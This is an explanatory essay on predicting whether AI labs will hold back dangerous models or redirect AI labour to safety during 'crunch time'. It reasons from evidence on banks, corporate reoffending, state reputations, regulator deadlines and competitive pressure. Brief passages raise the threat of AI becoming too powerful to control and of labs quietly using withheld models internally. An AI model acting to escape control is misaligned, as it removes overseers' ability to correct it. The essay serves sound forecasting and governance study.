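# Predicting how organizations behave in crunch time from their record under pressure

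## The question an observer is trying to answer

Predicting how an organization will behave in crunch time means using its past decisions to estimate whether it will act cautiously when caution matters most and requires the greatest sacrifice. Crunch time is the short period when an organization's decisions have the largest consequences and the pressure against caution is strongest. For a bank, it may be the weeks of a financial panic, and for a space agency, the days before a launch. For an AI lab, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI systems, it is the months after AI begins to automate AI research.

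Suppose such a lab tests a new model and finds that it could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and that the lab's current safeguards would not prevent this. The nearest rival is months behind. The lab can wait for better safeguards and lose part of its lead, or it can sell the model now. It can also withhold the model from customers but use it for the lab's own research, which outsiders might not notice for some time. A legislator deciding whether to rely on the lab's promises, or an employee deciding whether to stay, has to predict which of these the lab will do.

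Many labs have a plan for this situation in their safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy as of December 2025. Nine of the policies included conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight included conditions for halting its development. OpenAI's policy covers the case above almost exactly. A model that gives novices meaningful help with known biological threats reaches the "High" threshold, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Someone must still decide what counts as sufficient while a rival is catching up.

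### Crunch time and the plan for it

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher and former grantmaker who now works at METR, described what crunch time would mean for AI on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025. It begins when AI has fully or almost fully automated research and development at the leading lab, and perhaps at all of them. Advances that would otherwise take ten years or more might then take a year or two, or six months. Cotra thinks that on the default path, the world could have about twelve months before AI systems become too powerful for anyone to control. The systems at the start of that period would be very useful and not yet so dangerous.

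Cotra proposes that a lab use the interval to redirect as much AI labour as it can from further AI research to protective work: making the next generation of systems trustworthy, patching software flaws before attackers find them, and preparing for new pathogens. She finds some version of this in the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She treats it as a matter of degree, since a lab could put anywhere from nearly all to none of its AI labour into building better AI.

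The plan depends on a window long enough to use and on AI systems that are good at something besides AI research, but Cotra thinks it is most likely to fail because the labs will not redirect very much AI labour. They will face great pressure to stay ahead of competitors, and she guesses that a lab with the equivalent of 100,000 very able human workers might assign 100 of them to safety. In the introduction to the interview, Robert Wiblin observes that no company had committed to redirecting a specific share of its AI labour. Without a number, a lab could redirect a token amount and still say that it had followed its plan.

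In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a figure on how the company allocates computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July, and AI-driven research took about 12%. These figures cover only one week and don't commit Anthropic to any allocation in crunch time, but they give an observer a baseline. That matters because Cotra doubts that large corporations can make sudden jumps. She would rather see the safety share rise steadily as the systems improve, so that the last step is small.

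The same release bears on how close crunch time is. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, so Cotra's starting condition had not been met. The figure is less reliable because Claude models both studied the tasks and graded the degree of automation, but the rise over six months is steep even with a generous allowance for error.

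### Pressure, and why easy times reveal little

Pressure is anything that increases what an organization loses by being cautious, and it comes in three main kinds. When there is a deadline, delay can break a promise or disrupt other plans that depend on the date. When money is short, caution postpones revenue the organization needs. When there is a rival, an organization that waits may permanently lose customers, staff or a technical lead to somebody else.

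AI labs face pressure from deadlines, money and rivals. TechSpot reports that workers at OpenAI and Anthropic told the BBC about development pushes that can last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. Those accounts establish that product deadlines weigh heavily on staff, though long hours alone do not show that anyone skipped a safety check. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei, endorsed that sentence in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described the industry as racing for market share and investors' cash, and added that Anthropic was currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

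Different kinds of pressure can also combine. Cotra points out that a lab with competitors close behind and investors waiting for quarterly earnings would find it very hard to keep its best model off the market. She expects the leading companies to be within about a month of one another when crunch time begins, since none seems to have a durable advantage. The lab in the opening example has a rival months behind, so its choice is easier than the one she expects labs to face.

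Careful and careless organizations behave much alike when caution requires little sacrifice. Both publish principles, hire safety staff, and delay products that would not have sold anyway. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in September 2026 that AI development needs to slow down. The agreement did not by itself cost either company a sale. An executive who wanted goodwill could have made the same statement as one who meant it, so the statement does little to tell them apart. The parts of a safety framework that every lab has adopted also do little to distinguish the labs. For example, all twelve policies in METR's comparison contain something on accountability.

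Restraint is more informative when an organization gives up money, time or position that it wanted. OpenAI's pause in 2026 may be one example. Amodei (2026) wrote in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This claim describes the right kind of restraint, but it comes from an interested party. To use it, an observer needs to know the particular decisions, when they were made, and roughly how much Anthropic gave up each time.

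Quiet periods provide useful evidence only about how an organization has prepared. A lab that has never run a large safety programme may be unable to start one in a few weeks, even if its leaders want to by then. Preparation shows that an organization could hold back or redirect its effort, but it is much weaker evidence that the organization would choose to.

### From a worry to a forecast

"Will they act responsibly?" is a poor forecasting question because two people can watch the same lab for a year and still disagree about the answer, so neither learns that their judgement was off. A checkable question names an actor, a trigger, an action, a duration and a date. The table replaces the original question with two checkable ones, using illustrative thresholds.

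| Part | Holding back a model | Redirecting AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One named lab | One named lab |
| Trigger | The lab or an outside evaluator reports that a model has passed one of the lab's own danger thresholds before the required safeguards are ready | The lab reports that AI leads more than half of its AI research work |
| Action | No sale to customers and no use in the lab's own AI research | Safety work takes at least 25% of AI research compute |
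| Duration | 90 days in a row | Six months in a row, starting within three months of the trigger |
| Date | Trigger by 31 December 2027, answer by 30 June 2028 | Trigger by 31 December 2027, answer by 31 December 2028 |

Both are conditional questions. If the trigger never occurs, the forecast is void and doesn't count for or against the forecaster. A policy proposal from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, has a similar if-then form. It starts with a list of automated research activities that could pose severe risks and a threshold for each. Past a threshold, incentives would push resources towards either spreading existing AI capabilities more widely or making further automation safer. Offering that choice may be sensible policy, but a forecaster would have to treat the two outcomes separately, because a lab that moved its compute from research to serving paying customers would spread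 existing capabilities and do nothing for safety research.

Most of the ambiguity in the question comes from the action. Cotra stresses that purely internal use can be dangerous, since a lab might keep a model from the public and still use it to speed up building its successor. An observer who asked only about release would count this as restraint. The question also needs to specify how long a pause must last. If crunch time lasts about a year, a 90-day pause takes up a quarter of it, while a four-day pause could be an ordinary scheduling slip.

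The second question has a measurement problem that no wording fully removes. Cotra, discussing a possible law requiring that half of all compute go to safety, asked what would count as safety research and who would check. Anthropic cautions, as IT之家 noted, that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of compute does not directly measure total effort. A forecaster can reduce this problem by fixing the definition in advance and naming whose figures will decide the answer. Outside evaluators embedded in a lab would be a better source than its press office, and Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had begun working with some.

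### What the past might mean

After choosing a question, the observer has to decide what an earlier crisis implies about the next one. Economists who followed American banks through two financial crises have compared three rival expectations.

The organization may repeat itself, because its business model, its habits and the sort of people it promotes tend to outlast any single emergency and keep shaping its decisions. Cotra's remark that organizations have particular ways of doing things, with processes to match, fits this view.

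An organization may also learn from how it behaved under pressure. A company that cut a corner and suffered for it might replace its managers, rewrite its rules or give somebody the authority to say no, so a bad record could point towards better conduct. But an organization that took a risk and got away with it may wrongly conclude that the risk was small.

The last possibility is that each crisis is unique. The people have changed, the danger is different, and what happened before resulted largely from circumstances that will not recur. This view has some force for AI labs, since none has yet been through a period in which AI did nearly all of its research.

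An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. The base rate is how often the predicted behaviour occurs among comparable organizations in comparable situations. Suppose 20 out of 100 of these organizations held back. The probability of holding back is then 20%, and the odds, the ratio of organizations that held back to those that did not, are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

Now the observer learns that this organization once delayed an important product at real cost. The likelihood ratio is how much likelier that signal is from an organization that will hold back later than from one that will not. If 60% of the first group have such a delay in their past and 20% of the second group do, the ratio is 60 divided by 20, which is 3. Updating means multiplying the odds by the ratio:

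1/4 × 3 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Counting the organizations gives the same result. Of the 20 that held back, 12 had the costly delay on their record, and of the 80 that did not, 16 did. So 12 of the 28 organizations with the delay, or about 43%, held back. The signal more than doubles the probability but leaves it below one half. A published safety framework would change the estimate far less. If 95% of the organizations that held back had one and 90% of the others did, the ratio would be about 1.06 and the probability would rise from 20% to 21%.

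Each of the three expectations is a claim about the likelihood ratio. Take an organization that cut corners in its last crisis and was badly hurt. Someone who expects repetition might use a ratio of 1/3, which lowers the chance of restraint from 20% to about 8%. Someone who thinks every crisis is unique would use 1, which leaves the estimate at 20%. Someone who expects the organization to have learned might use 2, which raises the estimate to 33%, about four times the 8% that the first person drew from the same record.

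## How far behaviour in one crisis predicts behaviour in the next

Records from organizations that have been through more than one crisis can narrow the gap between those three estimates. Hundreds of American banks, for example, went through two financial panics nine years apart, and their daily stock prices reflected how much trouble each bank was in.

The earlier panic began in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt. Investors who had made large losses had to sell other securities to raise cash, and prices fell across many markets. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, lost 44% of its capital in a month. Citigroup and Chase Manhattan each lost about half their market value in two months. Robert Rubin, then US Treasury Secretary, called it the worst financial crisis in fifty years. The crisis that started in 2007 was worse but worked in a similar way. Investors lost heavily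 on securities that were supposed to carry little risk, sold what they could, and fled to safer assets.

### Banks in two financial crises

Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011) asked in *This Time Is the Same* whether a bank's losses in 1998 predicted its losses in 2007–08. If banks learn from a crisis, those hurt most in 1998 should have done better than others in 2007–08. If banks repeat their behaviour, those same banks should have done worse. If every crisis is unique, losses in the two crises should be unrelated.

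An executive's claim to have learned from one crisis is not enough to show that the firm will handle the next one better. Lehman Brothers' chief executive said in March 2008 that the firm had "learned a ton" in 1998, and Lehman went bankrupt that September. By one account, a Goldman Sachs executive who also drew lessons from 1998 won approval in 2004 to borrow for longer terms, so that the bank would depend less on lenders who could leave quickly. Only the Goldman account includes a change that an outsider could have checked.

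Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied 347 publicly listed US banks that existed both in July 1998 and at the end of 2006. For the earlier crisis, they measured how far each bank's share price fell from 3 August 1998 to its lowest point that year. The average fall was 26%. For the later crisis, they used the annualized return from July 2007 to December 2008, which averaged minus 31%.

Each additional percentage point that a bank lost in 1998 went with an additional annualized loss of 0.66 points in the 2007–08 crisis. A bank that had fallen by 36% in 1998 instead of the average 26% would therefore be expected to do about 6.6 points a year worse than average in the later crisis. The relation weakened somewhat but held when the economists adjusted for each bank's size, leverage (assets relative to the owners' equity) and exposure to the stock market. After those adjustments, a 1998 return one standard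 deviation (12.5 points) lower went with a return 6.1 points lower in the later crisis. For comparison, one standard deviation more leverage went with a return 7 points lower.

The relation is weak, however. The 1998 returns alone account for only about 6% of the variation in the later returns, a correlation of about 0.25. If both sets of returns followed a bell curve, someone who picked two banks at random and bet that the one with the worse 1998 would do worse again would win about 58% of the time.

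The effect also looks modest when counted in banks. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found 51 banks in the worst third in both crises, compared with about 39 expected by chance alone. The other numbers in this table can be calculated from that count and the sample size.

| | Worst third in 2007–08 | Other banks in 2007–08 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst third in 1998 | 51 | 65 | 116 |
| Other banks in 1998 | 65 | 166 | 231 |
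| Total | 116 | 231 | 347 |

Of the 116 banks that did badly in 1998, 44% also did badly later, compared with 28% of the other banks. A bad 1998 had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, meaning it was about 1.6 times as common among the banks that later did badly as among those that did not.

Most of the predictive power came from the worst performers. The 20% of banks that lost most in 1998 did about 23 points a year worse in the later crisis than the 20% that lost least, or 17 points after adjustments. The three groups in between did not differ reliably from the best group, so an excellent record was hardly more reassuring than an average one.

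The effect also came almost entirely from the larger half of the sample, banks with more than about $2 billion in assets. Small banks lost just as much on average in 1998, but their losses did not reliably predict how they would fare in the next crisis. Fahlenbrach and colleagues suggest that large banks may have counted on a government rescue, or that their business models may be harder to change.

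For these banks, performance in one period predicted performance in a later one only when both were periods of stress. When the economists replaced the 1998 crisis with a 50-day stretch starting in August 1997, the link to 2007–08 disappeared. The 1998 losses also did not predict how banks would do from July 2005 to December 2006, when markets were calm.

Losses in 1998 also predicted which banks would fail. Twenty-six of the 347, or 7.5%, failed between July 2007 and the end of 2009. Regulators closed 15 of them, and the others sold themselves at a discount, lost their stock exchange listing or filed for bankruptcy. Banks whose 1998 return was one standard deviation lower were 5 percentage points more likely to fail. Starting from the average rate of 7.5%, that means a 12.5% chance of failure, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Seven out of eight banks with such a record would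 still be expected to survive.

### Why a change of chief executive made no difference

Fahlenbrach and colleagues compared the 43% of banks that had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006 with the banks that had a new one, and found no difference in how well the 1998 record predicted losses in the next crisis. The record should have been a better predictor at banks that kept their chief executive if a bold personality had caused both sets of losses, and a worse one if living through 1998 had made chief executives cautious.

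An organization's record therefore still predicted its behaviour after the chief executive changed. The test does not rule out that boards replace one bold leader with another. In that case, the behaviour would still come from the leaders, though no single leader would explain why it persisted.

The 51 repeat losers had other things in common. Short-term borrowing made up 27% of their liabilities before the 1998 crisis, against 9% at other banks, and 18% against 8.5% before the later one. A bank that borrows this way depends on its lenders to keep renewing their loans, and in a panic many refuse. These banks' leverage was also about 30% higher than other banks' before both crises, so a given fall in the value of their assets destroyed a larger share of the owners' equity. They had grown 45% faster than other banks in the three years before 1998 and 70% faster in the three years before 2007.

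These traits explain only part of the persistence. Adding recent growth to the statistical model shrank the effect of the 1998 losses by about a quarter, but adding short-term funding did not change it. Some other lasting feature of the banks must account for the rest.

In the working paper, the economists attributed the link between the two crises to the banks' business model. The 2012 journal version of *This Time Is the Same* allows for a persistent "risk culture", a persistent business model, or both. The main figures did not change between versions. Sanders (2013), a digest also titled *This Time Is the Same*, gives the same 347 banks, 0.66 points, and findings about the worst fifth and the chief executives. The 5-point figure for failure comes from the working paper and from *Bank Performance in 1998 Explains Performance during the Recent Crisis* (2011), a summary by NBER, which issued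 the working paper. The journal abstract confirms that 1998 returns predicted failure but gives no number.

Forecasters need to know whether culture or the business model persists, because a business model is much easier to observe from outside. Nguyen, Nguyen and Sila (2018), in *Does Corporate Culture Affect Bank Risk-Taking?*, used data on individual loans and found that banks with a culture of control and safety had smaller loan losses. Differences in business model or in chief executives' pay or personal characteristics could not explain this. Bui, Fang and Lin (2018), in *The influence of risk culture on firm returns in times of crisis*, studied American non-financial companies during the dot-com crash and the 2007–09 crisis. They too found that risk culture predicted performance and that chief executives' characteristics did not. But they measured culture by the business model, so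 their result cannot separate the two.

### What the bank data leave out

The sample includes only banks that survived from 1998 to 2006, which could bias the result either way. If the most reckless banks collapsed or sold themselves in between, true persistence was stronger than the figures suggest. But if the owners of some badly hurt banks decided they had taken enough risk and sold to more cautious rivals, the sample leaves out banks that learned from the crisis, and true persistence was weaker. A list of today's leading AI labs has the same weakness, since a lab that gave up its position for the sake of caution might no longer be on it.

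Another limit is that share prices measure outcomes rather than the decisions a forecaster wants to know about. A bank can decide carefully and still lose money. Fahlenbrach and colleagues admit that some banks may have learned from 1998 and bought assets that seemed safer but did unexpectedly badly in 2007.

Some of their other results measure banks' decisions more directly. Banks that had lost more in 1998 had higher leverage in 2006 and held less of the core capital that absorbs losses. They were also expanding faster. A 1998 return one standard deviation lower was associated with asset growth 1.9 percentage points a year higher, about a sixth above the average. Neither their borrowing nor their growth suggests that the hardest-hit banks had become more cautious about their own finances.

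The estimate also depends on how the economists measured it. Extending the later crisis period to December 2009 reduced the effect by about a third. With a method that gives less weight to extreme cases, the effect was still substantial but less certain. The study covered only one pair of crises, both market panics, so it doesn't show how a bank that held firm in a panic would behave under a different kind of pressure.

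### Companies that break the law again

Legal records reflect conduct more directly, since the managers of a company that fixed prices could have refused. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies that each covered corporate offences over at least five years. A small group of companies tends to commit a large share of the offences. In a Dutch study of 567 chemical companies, 11% committed about a third of the violations that inspectors detected between 2007 and 2021. Among 3,385 large US companies from 1996 to 2013, nearly 85% almost never faced an enforcement action for the offences studied, while 2.9% faced them frequently.

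Several of the studies found that earlier offences predict later ones. Baucus and Near (1991), for example, followed 182 of the largest American companies from 1974 to 1983. Their statistical model fitted the data better when it included a company's earlier offences.

Simpson and Schell (2009) studied workplace safety violations at 55 American paper, oil and steel companies. Companies with more past violations than others also had more later on, as persistence would predict. But when they followed individual companies, the number of violations fell in subsequent years.

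Both results can be true. Suppose one company goes from 20 violations to 14 while another goes from 4 to 3. Both have improved, but the first still has a much worse record. Persistence describes how organizations compare with one another, so it is compatible with all of them improving. Some of the improvement may also be due to chance, because an organization that attracts attention after an unusually bad year will often have a more normal year next.

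A widely cited official figure comes from *Speech by Deputy Attorney General Monaco on Corporate Criminal Enforcement* (Monaco, 2021), which announced that between 10% and 20% of recent significant corporate criminal resolutions involved companies that had already had one. A resolution is the way a case ends, for instance with a guilty plea or with an agreement in which prosecutors hold off on prosecuting in exchange for promises of reform. Because the figure covers only companies that offended, it doesn't give the share of companies with a record that offend again, which an observer would need to make a prediction.

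How well a record predicts another offence depends on how many companies have a record. In an invented example, 10,000 companies have 100 resolutions among them, 15 of which involve companies with an earlier resolution. If 200 of the companies had a record, the offence rate would be 7.5% for those companies and about 0.9% for the rest. A record would then be a serious warning, although more than nine in ten companies with one did not reoffend. If 1,500 companies had a record, the rate would be 1% in both groups, and a record would predict nothing. Monaco did not say how many companies had an earlier resolution, so the 10–20% figure cannot be turned into a likelihood ratio.

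Monaco also told prosecutors to consider a company's full record, including misconduct quite unlike that in the current case, because it reflects the company's general commitment to obeying the law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform (2022), which represents business interests, objected that the new policies did not appear to be supported by data. The objection has some force, since the figure on repeat offenders does not show whether one kind of misconduct predicts another.

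In their review, Kluin and colleagues describe a reanalysis of 1,415 violations by 582 corporations, which scored each industry on how widely its violations were spread across six types of legislation. Violations were spread widely in most industries but were more concentrated in oil refining and metal manufacturing. The reviewers consider the evidence limited that corporate offenders are generalists, so a forecaster should give less weight to unrelated misconduct than to misconduct that closely resembles the behaviour being predicted.

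The setting may matter more than the company. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (Simpson and Koper, 1992) followed 38 corporations charged with serious antitrust violations between 1928 and 1981. It found some signs that past guilty verdicts made reoffending less likely, but the results were not robust. Industry characteristics had a much stronger effect. A company may keep breaking the law because it is still in the same market and under the same pressure, and its competitors may do likewise. If so, an observer who attributes the violations to the company's character will not expect its behaviour to change when the market does.

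Leadership also seems to matter more here than it did for the banks. In a later study of 43 manufacturers, included in Kluin and colleagues' review, Simpson and Koper found less offending after a change of chief executive. The difference may be because a new chief executive can forbid price-fixing on the first day, while changing how a large bank funds itself takes years. The samples are too small and too different to support firmer conclusions.

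All these studies count only the offences that the authorities discovered. Kluin and colleagues point out that inspectors who find a serious violation will return to check whether the company has fixed it, and may find more violations when they do. This extra scrutiny makes offending look more persistent than it is.

### States that have backed down

Scholars of international relations have long disputed whether a state's past resolve, meaning its willingness to risk war for what it wants, affects what happens to it in later confrontations. Press (2005), one of the sceptics, examined European politics in the 1930s and American–Soviet relations in the Cold War, and found no evidence that German or American leaders predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down. Press argues that they looked instead at how powerful the opponent was and how much it had at stake in the current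 dispute.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, replied that Press had set up a false choice, because leaders judge how much an opponent cares partly from its past conduct. That conduct can therefore shape their estimate of the opponent's interests even if no one mentions the old crisis. They also argued that Press had looked for the effects of reputation too late. Once a crisis is under way, leaders concentrate on new information, such as troop movements. A reputation for weakness should have its effect earlier, by encouraging someone to start the crisis.

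They tested this on 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001. A state that had yielded without using force in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as a state that had not yielded for ten years, even after they allowed for how often each state got into disputes. The increase fell to about 60% when they left out challenges by the country the state had yielded to. As with the banks, a change of leader made no detectable difference.

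A state that had recently backed down over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Backing down over other issues had a far smaller effect, which was not statistically significant.

These findings concern how other states respond to a record. They do not establish that a state that yielded once will yield again, and other states may be wrong to expect it. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its leaders reasoned that Britain would not fight because it had given way on colonial questions before, at Suez in 1956 and later in Rhodesia. The precedents were real and the issue was similar, but Britain sent a task force. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also cite research on long-standing rivals, which found that states that had backed down were more likely to start a later dispute, perhaps to repair their reputation. An organization that regrets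 having looked weak or reckless may likewise overcorrect.

The two sides have since moved closer together. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a critic of reputation arguments accepts that a state's record probably has some influence on potential adversaries, but rejects the idea that a country must intervene in one place to be believed in another. The two sides still disagree mainly about how far a lesson from one situation applies to the next.

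### Organizations that learned from failure

Studies of airlines and rocket makers provide the best evidence that organizations do not simply repeat their past behaviour. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) examined accidents and lesser incidents at US airlines and found that airlines whose earlier errors had varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. Airlines seem to search more deeply for explanations when the causes vary, and to settle more readily for an easy answer, such as blaming the pilot, when the errors are similar. The benefit was mainly to specialist airlines, while generalists learned more from the experience of others.

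Madsen and Desai (2010) found in *Failing to Learn?* that orbital launch organizations learned more from their failures than from their successes, and forgot what they learned from failure more slowly.

It is less surprising that banks did not learn in the same way. A rocket maker finds out within minutes that a launch has failed, can investigate the cause, and can soon test the remedy on another launch. Applying the lesson also serves its commercial interests. A bank that borrowed heavily in the years after 1998, by contrast, could make good profits until 2007. Fahlenbrach and colleagues note that their findings are consistent with banks serving their shareholders, because the gains in ordinary years may have outweighed the added risk of failure. Such a bank could understand what had gone wrong in 1998 and still choose to take the same risks.

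An organization can therefore become more competent after a failure without becoming more willing to make sacrifices, and crunch time requires both. A lab that once released a faulty model may build better tests, which is the kind of learning Madsen and Desai measured. Deciding whether to delay a profitable model because of the test results is closer to the choice banks faced between the crises.

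### The starting assumption an observer is entitled to

The evidence suggests that organizations have a mild tendency to repeat their behaviour from one crisis to the next. In the bank study, the likelihood ratio for a bad record was roughly 1.6 to 1.8, and an observer with no other information could multiply the odds of restraint by between 1/2 and 2/3. In the earlier example, where 20% of comparable organizations held back, that lowers the estimate for an organization that behaved badly in its last crisis to between 11% and 14%. This range is a rough judgement because it applies evidence about share prices to decisions.

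If an organization merely avoided disaster in one crisis, the estimated chance that it will do reasonably well in the next should rise only slightly. The banks that later did reasonably well were about 1.3 times as likely to have stayed out of the worst third in 1998 as those that later did badly. That ratio would raise an estimate of 20% to about 24%.

The forecaster who used a ratio of 1/3 for the organization that cut corners and was badly hurt assumed more persistence than the banks showed on average. That ratio could still be right for an extreme failure, if the organization is large and now faces the same kind of pressure with the same business model. A record from calm times, or from a very different kind of crisis, should barely change the base rate. An observer would need to see that the organization had changed whatever caused a painful failure, as a bank does when it stops relying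 on short-term loans, before using a ratio above 1 and counting that failure in its favour.

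## What deadlines, money trouble and rivals each do to safety decisions

The banks that did badly in the market panic of 1998 faced a very similar one in 2007. An AI lab's record is likely to cover more kinds of pressure. It might include a product hurried out to meet an announced date, a year in which cash nearly ran out, and a launch brought forward because a competitor had moved. To use such a record, an observer needs to know how, and how strongly, each kind of pressure usually affects safety decisions. Researchers have measured this best where organizations make the same kind of decision thousands of times, as when a regulator approves medicines or a garage inspects cars.

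### Deadlines

Since 1992, US law has set target times for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide on new drugs, about six months for priority drugs and ten months for the rest. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. The 95% confidence interval is wide (1.3 to 27.8) because few drugs are ever withdrawn for this reason.

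Three FDA employees, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, challenged this finding in the same journal a few months later. Carpenter stood by it, and in 2012 he and three new co-authors published a study that again linked approvals just before a deadline to later safety problems. Nardinelli and Lanthier joined in a further challenge in 2017. The estimate depends on so few withdrawals that reclassifying a handful of drugs can change it a great deal, so a forecaster can use this work for the direction of the effect but not for its size.

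Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, provide a separate test based on a much more common outcome, reports of adverse effects. They studied deadlines that no law imposes on drug regulators, such as the end of the year. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of approvals came in December, more than double the average for other months. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals in the week before Lunar New Year. Approvals did not rise before either holiday in places where it is not widely celebrated.

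Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs for the same kind of disease approved in other months of that year. The problem was worse when regulators had more catching up to do. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reports.

Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, which suggests that regulators had not left the hardest cases until last. To check whether companies had timed weak applications to arrive during the rush, Cohen and colleagues worked out when each American application was due for a decision. Drugs due in December had no more adverse effects than others, so the excess was associated with approval in December rather than with the due date.

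The main weakness is that these reports record harm but not how many people took the drug, so a popular drug will generate more of them. The American result held after adjustments for market size. But faster approval may help patients who would otherwise have waited, and the economists do not claim that the rush did more harm than good.

Their explanation for why hurried regulators approve drugs instead of rejecting them applies well beyond medicine. An approval counts as output immediately, while the harm from a bad one may take years to appear. A rejection brings immediate complaints from the company, and nobody sees the injuries it prevented. NASA's launch schedules created a similar imbalance, and so does an AI lab's announced release date.

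A hurried review can also do damage when a drug deserves approval, because regulators may get the dose or the warnings wrong. Similarly, a lab could start selling a model that passed shortened tests but whose safeguards nobody had time to attack properly. An observer who looks only at whether the lab delayed the launch would miss this.

### Money

Stock market analysts forecast company profits, and managers try hard not to fall short of the forecasts. A company that exactly meets its forecast, or beats it by a little, is more likely than others to have strained to do so. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used such results to identify companies under financial pressure. They matched forecasts to injury records from the US workplace safety agency for 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, using 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces.

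Companies that met or just beat their earnings forecasts had injury rates about 12% higher than other companies (about one worker in 24 a year, compared with one in 27), according to Caskey and Ozel's *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). The higher rates were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight. Managers can make these cuts without deciding to make the workplace more dangerous.

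The comparison group includes companies that missed their forecasts as well as those that beat them comfortably. Some of the companies that missed must have pushed their workers harder and still fallen short, which would make the measured gap too small. On the other hand, a company with a sudden rush of orders might both work its staff harder and narrowly beat its forecast, without any pressure from investors.

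Analysts also seem to do some good. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed. These companies also invested more in safety and were more likely to write safety clauses into their chief executives' contracts. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because outside scrutiny can make a company more careful in general, while a target just within reach tempts it to cut back. For an AI lab preparing to sell shares, the sale could bring both the scrutiny and the temptation.

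Airlines provide a test over a longer period. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986, asking whether an airline's operating margin (its profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) predicted its accidents in the following year. Using the previous year's margin avoids confusing the cause with the effect, since an accident itself costs money. In simplified form, the model was:

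expected accidents = departures × e^(a + b × last year's margin + other conditions)

The other conditions included flight length, experience and the share of international flights. Rose's main estimate of b was −0.97, so each extra percentage point of margin went with about 1% fewer accidents. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 points) higher went with about 7% fewer, which at the accident rates of the early 1980s means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

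This estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the relation became stronger and more certain when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. The same airline tended to be more dangerous after a less profitable year, which counts against the idea that good managers simply produce both profits and safety.

The effect depended heavily on the airline's size. For the smallest carriers in the sample, a 7.6-point fall in margin went with roughly 17% to 23% more accidents, while the largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the regulator may watch them more closely and leave them less room to cut back. The leading AI labs can raise enormous sums, but no agency inspects them as closely as the aviation regulator inspects a large airline, so it is hard to say whether they resemble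 the large carriers or the small ones.

In a later study, Madsen, who also studied rocket failures, examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7% less likely for each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal, in either direction. The risk was therefore highest near the goal, as it was for the companies Caskey and Ozel studied. Rose's model assumed a steady relation between profit and accidents, so it could not have shown such a peak.

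### Rivals

New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to run them at a fixed price. Because garages cannot compete on price, they may attract customers by passing cars that should fail. A customer whose car passes is likely to come back for repairs, which are worth far more than the test fee. A failed test made owners 11% less likely to return the following year.

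Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They compared pass rates by the number of competitors within 0.2 miles of each garage, adjusting for the model, age and mileage of the cars and for the neighbourhood. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by an average of 0.089 percentage points. Because only about 7% of cars failed, this meant that roughly one in every 80 cars that would have failed passed instead. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until a garage had five or six.

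Several further comparisons make it hard to blame anything but competition for customers:

| Comparison | Effect of each additional nearby rival on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| Garages testing only their own organization's vehicles | No increase |
| Cars from 1996–2000, whose test is easier to manipulate | Up by about 0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 onwards, whose test is harder to manipulate | About zero |
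| Garages in their first year of testing | Up by about 0.29 points |
| Established garages | Up by about 0.07 points |
| Luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages | About zero |

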